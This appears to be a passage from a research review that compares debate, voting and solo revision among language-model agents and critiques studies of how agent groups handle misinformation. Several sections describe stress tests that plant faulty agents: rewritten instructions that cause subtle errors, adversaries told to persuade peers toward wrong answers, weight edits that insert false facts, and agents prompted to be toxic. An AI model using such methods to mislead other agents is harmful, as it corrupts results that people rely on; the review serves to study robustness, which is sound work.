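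The crossover may have occurred because the sequential design had gained little from thinking and so had little to lose. Tran and Kiela instead take it as a sign that a structured pipeline can filter or stabilize damaged reasoning. In their results at the 100-token cap, which leaves almost no room to think, the single model scored 20.0% on these questions and the sequential design 22.0%. At 70% substitution they scored 20.0% and 22.5%, so heavy substitution seems to return both systems to roughly where they would be without usable thinking. The single model lost the six points it had gained from thinking, while the sequential design had gained only about one.

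Random corruption is also a poor stand-in for misinformation. Text with most of its tokens replaced is obviously broken and doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer, so a model can ignore it and return to the question. A coherent false claim looks like any other sentence and can lead every agent that believes it to the same wrong answer. An agent can also restate the claim in its own words, so the next agent receives a clean message with no sign of a problem. The distractors were readable but irrelevant, and they lowered the single model's score by less than a point. None of the four methods combined readable text with a relevant falsehood.

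### Tasks that agents can divide

A chain of facts gives a group little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied longer tasks in which agents use tools and react to the results. The revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, task and layout, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent layout, three agents work separately and a final step combines their outputs without a majority vote. In the centralized layout, a coordinator assigns work to three agents and checks it. In the decentralized layout, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid layout adds direct messages between agents to the centralized one.

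| Average success over nine models (%) | Single | Independent | Centralized | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents, since one can examine revenue while another examines costs. In PlanCraft, however, each action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

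The independent layout helps separate the effect of communication from the effect of extra agents. On the financial questions, it gained 20 of the 28 points that the centralized team gained, without any communication between agents. On the other three tasks, combining the agents' separate work lowered success well below the single agent's, and communication recovered some or all of the loss. Neither comparison shows whether communication would beat several complete attempts by one agent with a good method for choosing among them. The groups also did more work. A debate took 26 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent.

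Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. On two programming benchmarks, 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs fitted this rule, though each pair had only 20 problems. The rule depends more on a model's success at the task than on its general strength. Three later models had the same score on a general capability index, but on web research the best of four multi-agent layouts raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

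The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The threshold depends on how the benefit of adding agents changes with single-agent success, but the regression term for that relationship is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The term they cite as still significant is single-agent success itself, which shows only that systems do better on easier tasks. A low baseline also does not guarantee a benefit. Qwen's single-model accuracy on MuSiQue never exceeded 27.1%, yet debate lowered it at every cap of 500 tokens or more.

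Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid layout and 4.4 for the centralized one, with a single agent set at 1. Google Research's blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* describes this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but such a rate could not exceed 100%. The figures cannot be ratios of failed tasks either, because single agents failed 53% of the time and no system could fail even twice as often. Independent agents failed 63% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2.

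The figures come from analyzing the tokens in the agents' transcripts, and the paper applies one value per layout to every benchmark. In the regression, error amplification has no significant effect on success by itself. The paper reports that independent agents made only 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while the layouts with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average. This is some evidence that checking helps with ordinary mistakes. But the figures do not measure how well a group resists a misinformed member, because the researchers did not plant a false belief in one agent and follow it through the group.

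## Debate compared with models that revise alone

Comparing debate with a vote over the opening answers can't show whether a difference comes from seeing peers' answers or from having extra turns to reconsider, because debating agents get both. In solo revision, each agent gets the extra turns but doesn't see its peers' answers, and the group still votes at the end. Any difference between the results of debate and solo revision, beyond chance, therefore comes from seeing the peers' answers.

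Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran this control with teams of ten identical agents that answered once and revised twice. Each team used one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. One task was GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into GSM8K's word problems. The other was MMLU-Hard, which consists of MMLU questions on college mathematics, college physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen worked on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other pairing of model and task used 100 questions, with three runs of each. Each debating agent read all nine peers' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning.

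| Accuracy (%) | Single answer | Debate | Solo revision | Unrelated reasoning | Debate's tokens ÷ solo revision's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 2.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
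| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 2.7 |

The top row shows why the control matters. At least one of Qwen's ten opening answers contained the right number on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. Debate scored 58.8%. A researcher who compared debate only with the opening vote would attribute a gain of at least 19 points to the peers, yet the agents scored slightly higher when they revised alone. The first prompt asked for at most four lines of working, which is not much for arithmetic with large numbers, and a second turn gave each agent a chance to redo the calculation.

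Solo revision beat debate in every row, though some of the gaps are small or depend on the settings. Llama's two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard came from runs at a sampling temperature of 0.4. At 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and solo revision 60.0%. Ministral's gap on MMLU-Hard is three points in the table, which uses the runs with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. With a limit of 350 tokens, the gap was 26 points, because 82% of the debaters' final replies reached the limit before stating an answer.

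Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solo revision, though the lower figure is 2.2 when calculated from their totals. Most of the extra tokens were input that the agents read. On each GSM-Hard problem, Qwen agents wrote about 2,400 tokens when debating, hardly more than when revising alone, but read 15,800 instead of 3,100. Letting each agent read two peers instead of nine cut the total to 8,251 tokens and left accuracy at 59.7%, still below solo revision.

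Debate beat solo revision twice in smaller follow-up tests, which mostly used 100 questions per task. With the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, against 87% for solo revision and 86% for the opening vote. A mixed team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard by debating and 50% by revising alone. On the other task, solo revision did better in both cases, by 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B on GSM-Hard and by 6.5 points for the mixed team on MMLU-Hard.

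### Reasoning about a different problem

The "unrelated reasoning" column comes from a second control. The agents received the same revision prompt, but with reasoning about other problems from the same dataset in place of their peers' reasoning about the question. This keeps the prompt long but removes anything relevant a peer could contribute.

In five of the six rows, the irrelevant text led to higher accuracy than the relevant text. This does not show that irrelevant text helps in general, because the inserted passages were competent worked solutions. They may have shown the agents a useful calculation or format, and they contained no wrong answer to the question being asked that an agent could copy.

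The control is most informative for Ministral on GSM-Hard. Unrelated reasoning lowered its accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, and debate lowered it to 20.7%. Since unrelated text alone caused a 17-point drop, much of the 28-point drop under debate probably came from a crowded prompt rather than persuasion.

### Three measures of failure

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways a debate can go wrong and report a number for each. These numbers are hard to interpret without the same measurements for agents that revise alone.

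The paper defines "modal sycophancy" as giving up one's own reasoning to adopt the most common peer answer from the previous round. The highest rate in the main experiments was 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. But the count includes every agent whose answer matches the majority's, even if it gave that answer from the start, and on average 87.2% of a team agreed before any agent had read its peers' answers. A rate of 85.5% is therefore possible without any conformity. The peers' influence is easier to see in the final level of agreement, which was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after solo revision.

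The "vulnerability rate" is the share of correct answers that agents replace with wrong ones in the next round. It reached 70.0% for Ministral on GSM-Hard and was between 7% and 21% elsewhere. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, it was 6.9% in debate and 6.2% in solo revision, so nearly all of that loss comes from revising rather than from the presence of peers.

The "oracle gap" is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer but the vote picks another. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one debater was right on 53.0% of questions and the team on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points, compared with about 19 points for solo revision. On MMLU-Hard, solo revision had the larger gap with all three models; for Llama, it was 41.7 points, compared with 24.3 for debate. Agents that never read one another keep giving varied answers, and ten varied answers to a four-option question will often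 include the right one, so a large gap is not evidence that debate did harm.

A direct comparison of debate and solo revision is more convincing. In 100 cases, Ministral agents revising alone solved a GSM-Hard problem that Ministral debaters failed. In 56 of those cases, most of the debaters had started with the right answer.

### Larger tests that disagree

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model and far more questions. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent then revised its answer once under each of three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

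Agents changed 37% of their answers when revising alone, so counting every change during a debate as persuasion would greatly overstate the peers' influence. The wording of the control prompt also affects how often agents change their answers. On a set of science questions, they changed 8.8% when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Debate helped individual agents more than solo revision did. On the contested questions, the average agent was right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after revising alone and 45.9% after debate. But over all 4,900 questions, the accuracy of the group's vote rose from 76.22% to 77.35% with either method, and debate used 57% more tokens. Debate corrected 107 group answers that solo revision got wrong and spoiled 107 that it got right. An agent's improvement can easily leave the vote unchanged, as when a lone dissenter joins a majority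 that was already going to win.

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its debate and solo revision also started from the same saved answers, and the solo revisers kept the debate's prompt but saw only their own previous response. Debate was more accurate than solo revision by 1.4 to 4.8 points in all twelve multiple-choice settings, each with 2,000 questions. This is the best evidence that identical agents can gain from reading one another's responses, and it is stronger than any of Bertalanič and Fortuna's 100-question comparisons. It rules out the general claim that peers add nothing beyond time to reconsider.

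### What agreement is worth after a debate

The experiments agree much better about convergence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 models estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, on 529 questions, and measured errors in orders of magnitude. Over two revisions, the teams' average error fell by 0.021 with peers and by 0.029 without them, both tiny next to errors of about two orders of magnitude. The typical spread of answers within a team fell from 0.221 to 0.048 with peers, and rose to 0.427 when the agents worked alone. Reading one another had brought the agents together without bringing them closer to the truth. (A program garbled some of the numbers that agents saw in 22.5% of the teams, but leaving those teams out barely changes the comparison.)

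Batra and colleagues compared the opening vote, debate and solo revision on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety. Three copies of a model answered each question, then either debated or revised alone for three rounds. On 600 of the questions, they continued for twelve.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus opening vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
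| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus solo revision (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective voters after three rounds, debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after three rounds, solo revision | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

The accuracy gains are small, and Llama's could be due to chance. The vote that Batra and colleagues call compute-matched counts three answers, while the debate produces twelve, so a vote over twelve answers might have erased the gains. Solo revision runs for as many rounds as the debate, and debate's accuracy advantage over it was inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma.

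Debate clearly beat solo revision only for Llama, because revising alone made Llama less accurate. Only 14% of Llama's solo groups made no further changes after the first revision, compared with 70% of its debating groups, so debate may have helped it settle on an answer. However, the opening vote was nearly as accurate as the debate, so a system using Llama could get most of the benefit by not revising at all. Solo revision can be a weak baseline when revision does harm, so a fair test should also compare debate with the opening vote.

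Debate also removed almost all of the agents' independence. A second opinion would be most useful on questions where the three opening answers were not unanimous. On those questions, by the formula for correlated errors, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, while three solo revisers were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

Agreement among agents is weaker evidence that their answer is correct when they copy one another. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so when they agree, their answer is correct about 93% of the time. If two of them copy the third, they always agree, and their answer is correct 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the unanimous answer can't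 tell which case produced it.

Batra and colleagues' debaters were close to the copying case. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous, so unanimity could hardly be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the contested questions with a reference answer, 40 to 57% of the debating groups agreed unanimously on a wrong answer, compared with 9 to 21% of the solo groups. These shares are imprecise because they come from only about 45 groups. About 36% of the solo groups reached unanimity, and disagreement in the rest was at least a sign that the question was difficult.

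When a group began split two to one and was unanimous after three rounds of debate, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. For Qwen, the share was 76% both when the final answer was right and when it was wrong.

The agents' written reasoning often justified a choice they had already made, so it was not an independent check on their answers. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer just after they had read their peers' responses, before they had written any reasoning. Of the Qwen agents that went on to change their answers, 65% of those in debate already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those revising alone. The peers' reasoning still moved Qwen about twice as much as their bare answers did, so the early switching does not mean that the agents merely counted votes.

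### Hallucination in clinical explanations

A group's answers can improve while the reasons it gives for them get worse. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, looked for hallucinations in the explanations that accompany medical answers. They defined hallucinations as claims that contradict the evidence or have no support in it. They used 200 items from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about patients' discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. A judge model split each explanation into single claims and checked them against reference material.

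The study compared one model with three layouts in which every agent ran on that same model. In the panel, three specialists answer and a moderator keeps only what at least two of them support. In the debate, three agents exchange answers over two rounds and a fourth writes the final answer. In the hierarchical layout, three agents propose answers, three more improve on them, and a final agent combines the results.

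The groups did better at the task in 23 of 36 comparisons. Twelve of the 36 differences in hallucination were distinguishable from chance. Hallucination decreased in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and increased in the other eight, across DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B. No layout was reliably better than another, and going from three agents to seven changed little.

Jang and colleagues suspected that the outcome depends on how well a model corrects itself, because in every layout the agents rewrite text written by copies of the same model. They showed each model the errors in its own explanations and asked it to answer again.

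| Average change in hallucination rate (points) | After seeing its errors | Working in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.3 | +1.7 |

The two columns rank the four models identically, which would happen by chance one time in 24, so the link is suggestive at best. The test is also easier than solo revision, because a model that revises alone has to find its errors first. Another experiment fits the same explanation. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama as the final agent in Llama's hierarchical group, the share of factually contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%, close to the 4.2% that GPT-5.4-mini produced alone.

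The single-model baseline used less compute than the groups. It answered once, without revising, while the panel made four model calls per item and the other two layouts made at least seven. Rewriting its own explanation several times might also have made GPT-5.4-mini hallucinate less and Llama hallucinate more. The study therefore shows that adding a group can help one model and harm another, but without a solo-revision control it cannot show that the exchange between agents caused either effect.

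## Robustness claims from experiments with faulty agents

Most of the experiments so far gave every agent the same clean question. Other researchers have planted a faulty agent in the group by rewriting its instructions so that it made mistakes, altering its messages, editing its knowledge, or telling it to argue for a wrong answer. An exposure-matched vote can include any of these faults, but only two of the five main studies report such a vote.

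### Ranking team structures

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested six existing multi-agent systems with one faulty member each. Two of the systems are linear, which means agents pass work down a line, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. Two are flat, so agents talk as equals. Two are hierarchical, as when two debaters argue and a judge decides. The tasks were writing Python programs, solving trick arithmetic puzzles, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot replies is better.

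The researchers inserted errors in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote one agent's instructions so that the agent kept its role but introduced mistakes that were hard to notice. In the second, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The second method gives much better control over the number of errors.

| Average score over four tasks | Single model | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
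|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no fault | 48.0 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 21.7 | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 31.7 | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, no fault | 60.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | – | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | – | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |

Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7, averaged over both models and both kinds of fault. The paper reports these losses as percentages, but they are points on a 100-point scale. The order was the same in a further test with Llama-3.1-70B.

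Dilution probably explains part of this ranking. In a linear team, the faulty agent was the only coder, so every later agent worked from bad code. In a hierarchical team, the faulty agent was a debater or a solver, and the agent at the top could also see answers from clean agents working on the same problem. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to these alternative answers.

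The main experiment also never corrupted the agent at the top. In smaller tests on linear and flat teams, corrupting the agent that assigns the work did more damage than corrupting the one that does it. One hierarchical team scored 28% on the arithmetic puzzles without a fault, 20% when its solver's messages contained errors, and 12% when its planner's messages did too. There were only 50 puzzles, but the results suggest that a hierarchy protects against errors mainly when its top agent is not faulty.

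The strength of the fault also varied by model. Instructions rewritten to cause subtle mistakes lowered the scores of GPT-4o's linear teams by 37 points and those of GPT-3.5's by only 17, probably because the stronger model is better at following such instructions. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), a study of linear teams at different model sizes, describes a "compliance-correction symmetry", in which larger models are better at both sabotage and repair.

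### Why the ranking does not settle the comparison with one model

A drop in score compares a team only with itself before the fault. Teams can therefore be ranked clearly by resilience even if a single model outperforms all of them. With GPT-3.5, linear teams scored highest without a fault and lowest with one, but neither ranking measures how they compare with a single model given the same resources.

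Huang, Zhou and colleagues did test a faulty single model, in an appendix. All three structures scored higher than it did, and the researchers concluded that all three are more resilient. But every team had at least one clean member and the single model had none, so dilution could explain the gap. The conclusion also depends on the measure. Altered messages cost the single model 16.3 points and the linear teams 17.4. (The single model's 21.7 under rewritten instructions does not match its four task scores, which average 24.8. The translation score is identical to the one without a fault, so it may be a copying error.)

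The experiments did not include a matched vote, but their settings allow a rough estimate of how one would have scored. All the models ran at temperature zero, so two clean answers would almost always agree and outvote a corrupted one. The vote would then score about the same as a single clean answer, which is 48.0 for GPT-3.5 and 60.5 for GPT-4o. Across the four faulty conditions, hierarchical teams averaged 0.6 points above that level, flat teams 4 points below and linear teams 17 points below. By this estimate, hierarchical teams, the most resilient structure, did about as well as a vote without discussion.

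The study's strongest evidence for collaboration comes from a test in which the researchers told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. On programming, these changes raised the score of a linear team with a sabotaged coder from 43.3% to 75.0%. The team scored 76.2% without a fault, and a clean single answer scored 58.4%. However, the inspector is an extra clean agent, and this team could also run its code through a compiler. The compiler seems to explain why syntax errors barely affected the team (75.6%) while errors in the program's logic cut its score to 40.9%. A fair baseline would give one model the same compiler and several attempts.

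Some injected errors even raised scores. In one case, an agent noticed the planted bug and asked for a correction, and its partner also fixed a bug that was already there. A single model told to recheck its work might have found that earlier bug too, so such cases need a control in which one model revises its own work.

### False knowledge that a team can work around

The strongest claim that groups repair false beliefs comes from Ju and colleagues, whose coding teams did about as well when one of three coders had a false piece of knowledge as when none did. Each team also had a project manager and an agent that ran the code, and attempted each of 164 problems five times. To introduce the false knowledge, two editing methods, ROME and MEND, changed the coder's weights, while a third, IKE, put the false statement in the coder's prompt.

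| Task success (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | InternLM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false knowledge | 30.7 | 71.5 | 5.0 |
| ROME | 29.9 | 71.0 | 5.4 |
| MEND | 28.9 | 71.3 | 3.9 |
| IKE | 31.2 | 71.7 | 3.5 |

The proposed mechanism is self-repair, in which the team finds a solution that does not need the false fact. In one example, the researchers edited a coder agent to encode the false fact that Python's method for adding an item to a list is `add()` instead of `append()`. Without the edit, the team used `append()` in all five attempts at a number-sequence problem. With the edit, it avoided the method in three of five attempts, for instance by writing out the updated list in full.

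Across all the problems, the evidence for self-repair is weak. Without any edit, 62% of the Qwen teams' programs did not use the piece of knowledge targeted by the edits, so a false version of it could have affected only a minority of them. After the edits, the share not using it rose by 1.5 to 3.2 points for Qwen, which could be chance with 820 programs per condition. The largest rise was 5.6 points, for InternLM, which solved almost none of the problems.

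The false knowledge also may not have done any harm for the team to repair. Llama teams with a misinformed coder often did better than teams without one, scoring 45.1% against 42.4% after three rounds of interaction and 26.3% against 21.3% with five coders. Ju and colleagues suggest that the false statement may have hinted that the problem needed a particular method. They did not test one misinformed coder working alone. If its score did not fall either, the experiment would not show whether teammates protect against false knowledge.

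More false facts did not clearly lower the teams' task success either. With ten ROME edits, the share of Llama's attempts that produced any program fell from 99% to 62%, but task success fell by only 1.5 points. With ten false statements in the prompt instead, 97% of attempts still produced a program, so the drop probably came from damage to the edited model's weights rather than from the false beliefs.

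The paper also treats disagreement between different models as a benefit. Replacing two of a Llama team's three coders with Qwen and InternLM raised its success rate from 30.7% to 46.8%. But an all-Qwen team scored 71.5%, so the gain may come from adding a better programmer rather than from disagreement.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) later narrowed their claim. Their October 2025 revision, retitled *When Disagreements Elicit Robustness*, added factual reasoning tasks, which usually have only one chain of evidence leading to the answer. False knowledge had a limited effect on programming but substantially reduced success on these tasks, and the teams rarely found a way around it. A programmer can remove duplicates from a list in many ways, but someone who needs a person's birthplace to answer a question has no substitute for it. Most misinformation is more like a wrong birthplace, so the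 programming result is a poor guide to how groups handle it.

### Harmful partners and persuasive adversaries

Two studies from 2024 have instructive designs, although the models they used are now far out of date. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, published that January, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) paired agents instructed to be harmless, neutral or harmful. The two agents in each pair answered requests chosen to provoke harmful replies, then read each other's answers and revised twice. A classifier scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The baselines were a single answer and a form of solo revision in which an agent refined its own answer.

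| Toxicity score, Llama-2 agents | Opening answer | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent revising alone | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Harmful agents debating each other | 0.62 | 0.52 and 0.53 |
| Harmful agent debating a harmless one | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| The harmless agent in that debate | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Two harmful agents improved no more by debating than one did by revising alone, so the additional benefit came from having a harmless partner. That partner became more toxic during the debate. In a pair of GPT-3 agents, the harmful agent's score rose from 0.67 to 0.83 and its neutral partner's rose from 0.20 to 0.67.

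Chern and colleagues concluded that debate can reduce toxicity when a safer model takes part. Debate did reduce the harmful agent's toxicity, but the harmless Llama agent's opening answer was safer than either agent's final answer. A system that could tell which agent to trust would do better to use that opening answer and skip the debate. A majority vote was not possible because there were only two agents and their replies were free text.

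In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions so they could count votes. They gave one of three agents a wrong answer and told it to persuade the others. The agents answered and then revised twice, and each time the researchers reminded the adversary to keep its position. They report that group accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40% when an adversary took part. Part of such a loss comes from having one fewer honest vote, and part can come from the adversary changing the other agents' minds.

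Their results also provide a way to separate the two. The vote on the opening answers already includes the adversary's wrong answer, so it can serve as the exposure-matched baseline for the final vote.

| Final vote minus opening vote (points) | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
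| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, MedMCQA tests medical knowledge, and Scalr tests legal reasoning. Debate lowered accuracy in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though it used nine answers and the vote used only three. Because the adversary's vote is already lost, a correct majority needs both honest agents, so the adversary only has to persuade one of them. GPT-4o was the exception. Its gains and losses almost cancelled out, and its honest agents moved away from the adversary's answer during the debate.

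Adding agents on TruthfulQA raised the group's accuracy, but accuracy still fell by about the same amount between the opening and final votes. The larger groups therefore benefited from dilution, not from better resistance to persuasion. Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help the honest agents recover, and warning them about a possible adversary helped only some models. When the adversary chose the most convincing of several drafted arguments, the loss on TruthfulQA grew by about seven points for both GPT models, an effect that could not occur in a vote among agents that never read the arguments.

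This is a harsher test than ordinary misinformation, because the adversary could never accept a correction, while an honest agent that has read something false can. Becker and colleagues later ran the first systematic exposure-matched test of honest agents that had read false information. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a single adversarial agent can significantly influence a group's debate.

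### An early vote with one inverted agent

*Multi-LLM QA with Embodied Exploration* (Patel, Dorbala and colleagues, 2024) compared voting with debate. Three GPT-4-turbo agents separately explored a virtual house and noted the objects they saw. Each agent then answered questions about whether a certain object was in a certain room. The group's answer was either a majority vote on these replies or a vote after two rounds of debate. In four of the eight houses, the researchers repeated the test after swapping one agent's "yes" and "no" answers.

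| Locations in the house | Vote, no inversion (%) | Debate, no inversion (%) | Vote, one inverted (%) | Debate, one inverted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 58.9 |
| 53 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 |
| 145 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| 215 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 43.0 |

With one agent inverted, debate scored 0.7 to 2.5 points below the vote in all four houses. Patel and colleagues conclude that the inverted agent swayed groups that would otherwise have answered correctly. The table does not support that explanation well. Debate scored almost exactly the same with and without the inversion, and the gap grew because the vote improved.

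Inverting one agent's answers should improve a group's vote only if that agent is usually wrong, since inversion then makes it usually right. In three of the four houses, the groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing on questions split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. The answer key was also unreliable because it came from an object detector that reported toilets in living rooms. Debate may have changed so little because the inverted agent still had its own observations in its prompt and could return to its original answer.

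The differences are also small. The scores are consistent with only 90 to 300 test answers per house, which would make the gaps two to six answers. The experiment is an early example of the right comparison, but it is weak evidence that a faulty agent does more damage in a debate than in a vote.

The five designs differ in the claims they can support:

| Study | Vote with the same fault | Can support | Cannot support |
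|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zhou and colleagues | No | Some team structures lose less than others when one worker is faulty | Any structure beats a matched vote |
| Ju and colleagues | No | One false programming fact has little effect on a coding team | Discussion prevented the damage |
| Chern and colleagues | No | A harmless partner makes a harmful agent less toxic | Debate is safer than using the harmless agent alone |
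| Amayuelas and colleagues | Yes, with a third as many answers | Debating a persistent adversary made most of the tested models less accurate | Debate does the same harm when the misinformed agent is honest |
| Patel and colleagues | Yes, on the opening answers | Debate had no visible advantage over voting | The inverted agent misled the others |

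## When most or all agents have read the false passage

When one of three agents has read a false passage, the other two can outvote it. When two or three have read it, they form the majority, so a vote tends to keep the false answer. Voting is weakest in these cases, which are also where debate has its clearest lead in the experiments on misinformation.

### Why extra votes can make an error more certain

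If every sample's prompt contains the passage, all the samples are drawn from the same probability distribution. As the number of samples grows, the share giving each answer approaches that answer's probability. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer given the passage, and removes only random departures from it.

A small shift in the probabilities can reverse the result of a large vote. Suppose a model that hasn't read the passage gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35%, and various other wrong answers 25%. A large enough vote will almost always be right. If the passage swaps the first two figures, the accuracy of one sample falls by only five points, but a large enough vote will almost always be wrong.

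The table shows the effect for two-option questions and a model whose accuracy averages 30% after it reads the passage. The two columns differ in how that accuracy varies across questions.

| Independent votes | Right 30% of the time on every question | Right 90% of the time on a quarter of questions, 10% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 26% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 15 | 5% | 25% |

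In the first column, a vote among fifteen answers is right only 5% of the time. Real scores fall much less steeply because a passage misleads a model on some questions and hardly affects it on others, as in the second column. The vote's accuracy in that column levels off at 25%, the share of questions on which the right answer is still more probable.

### Spelling errors that every sample reads

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested votes of up to 25 samples on damaged questions. They call each sample an agent, but the samples never communicate. The researchers used six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics questions: GSM8K, MATH, the mathematics parts of MMLU, and MultiArith (simple word problems).

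The questions were damaged in three ways: by inserting random punctuation at three intensities, by adding keyboard typos to important words, and by replacing words with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Every sample in a vote came from the same damaged question.

| Average accuracy (%) | One sample | Ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 68.8 | 78.9 |
| Punctuation, lowest intensity | 67.2 | 76.9 |
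| Punctuation, highest intensity | 65.2 | 74.7 |
| Keyboard slips | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6 | 70.2 |

Voting over ten samples raised accuracy by about ten points in every row, so the damaged questions stayed about as far behind the clean ones. Wikipedia misspellings lowered accuracy by 8.2 points with one sample and 8.7 with ten votes. Yet ten votes on misspelled questions scored higher than one sample on clean questions. An experimenter who compared only those two scores could wrongly conclude that voting had made the model robust to misspellings. Averaged over all conditions, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five samples.

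Alavi and colleagues also report an attack success rate. They take the questions that a vote of a given size gets right when clean, and calculate the share that a vote of the same size gets wrong when damaged. (The numerator of the formula printed in the paper also includes questions the vote got wrong when clean. That version could exceed 100%, and the reported rates fit the verbal definition.) Averaged over the question sets, the rate stayed almost flat as votes were added. For Wikipedia misspellings, it was typically still above 10% with 25 votes.

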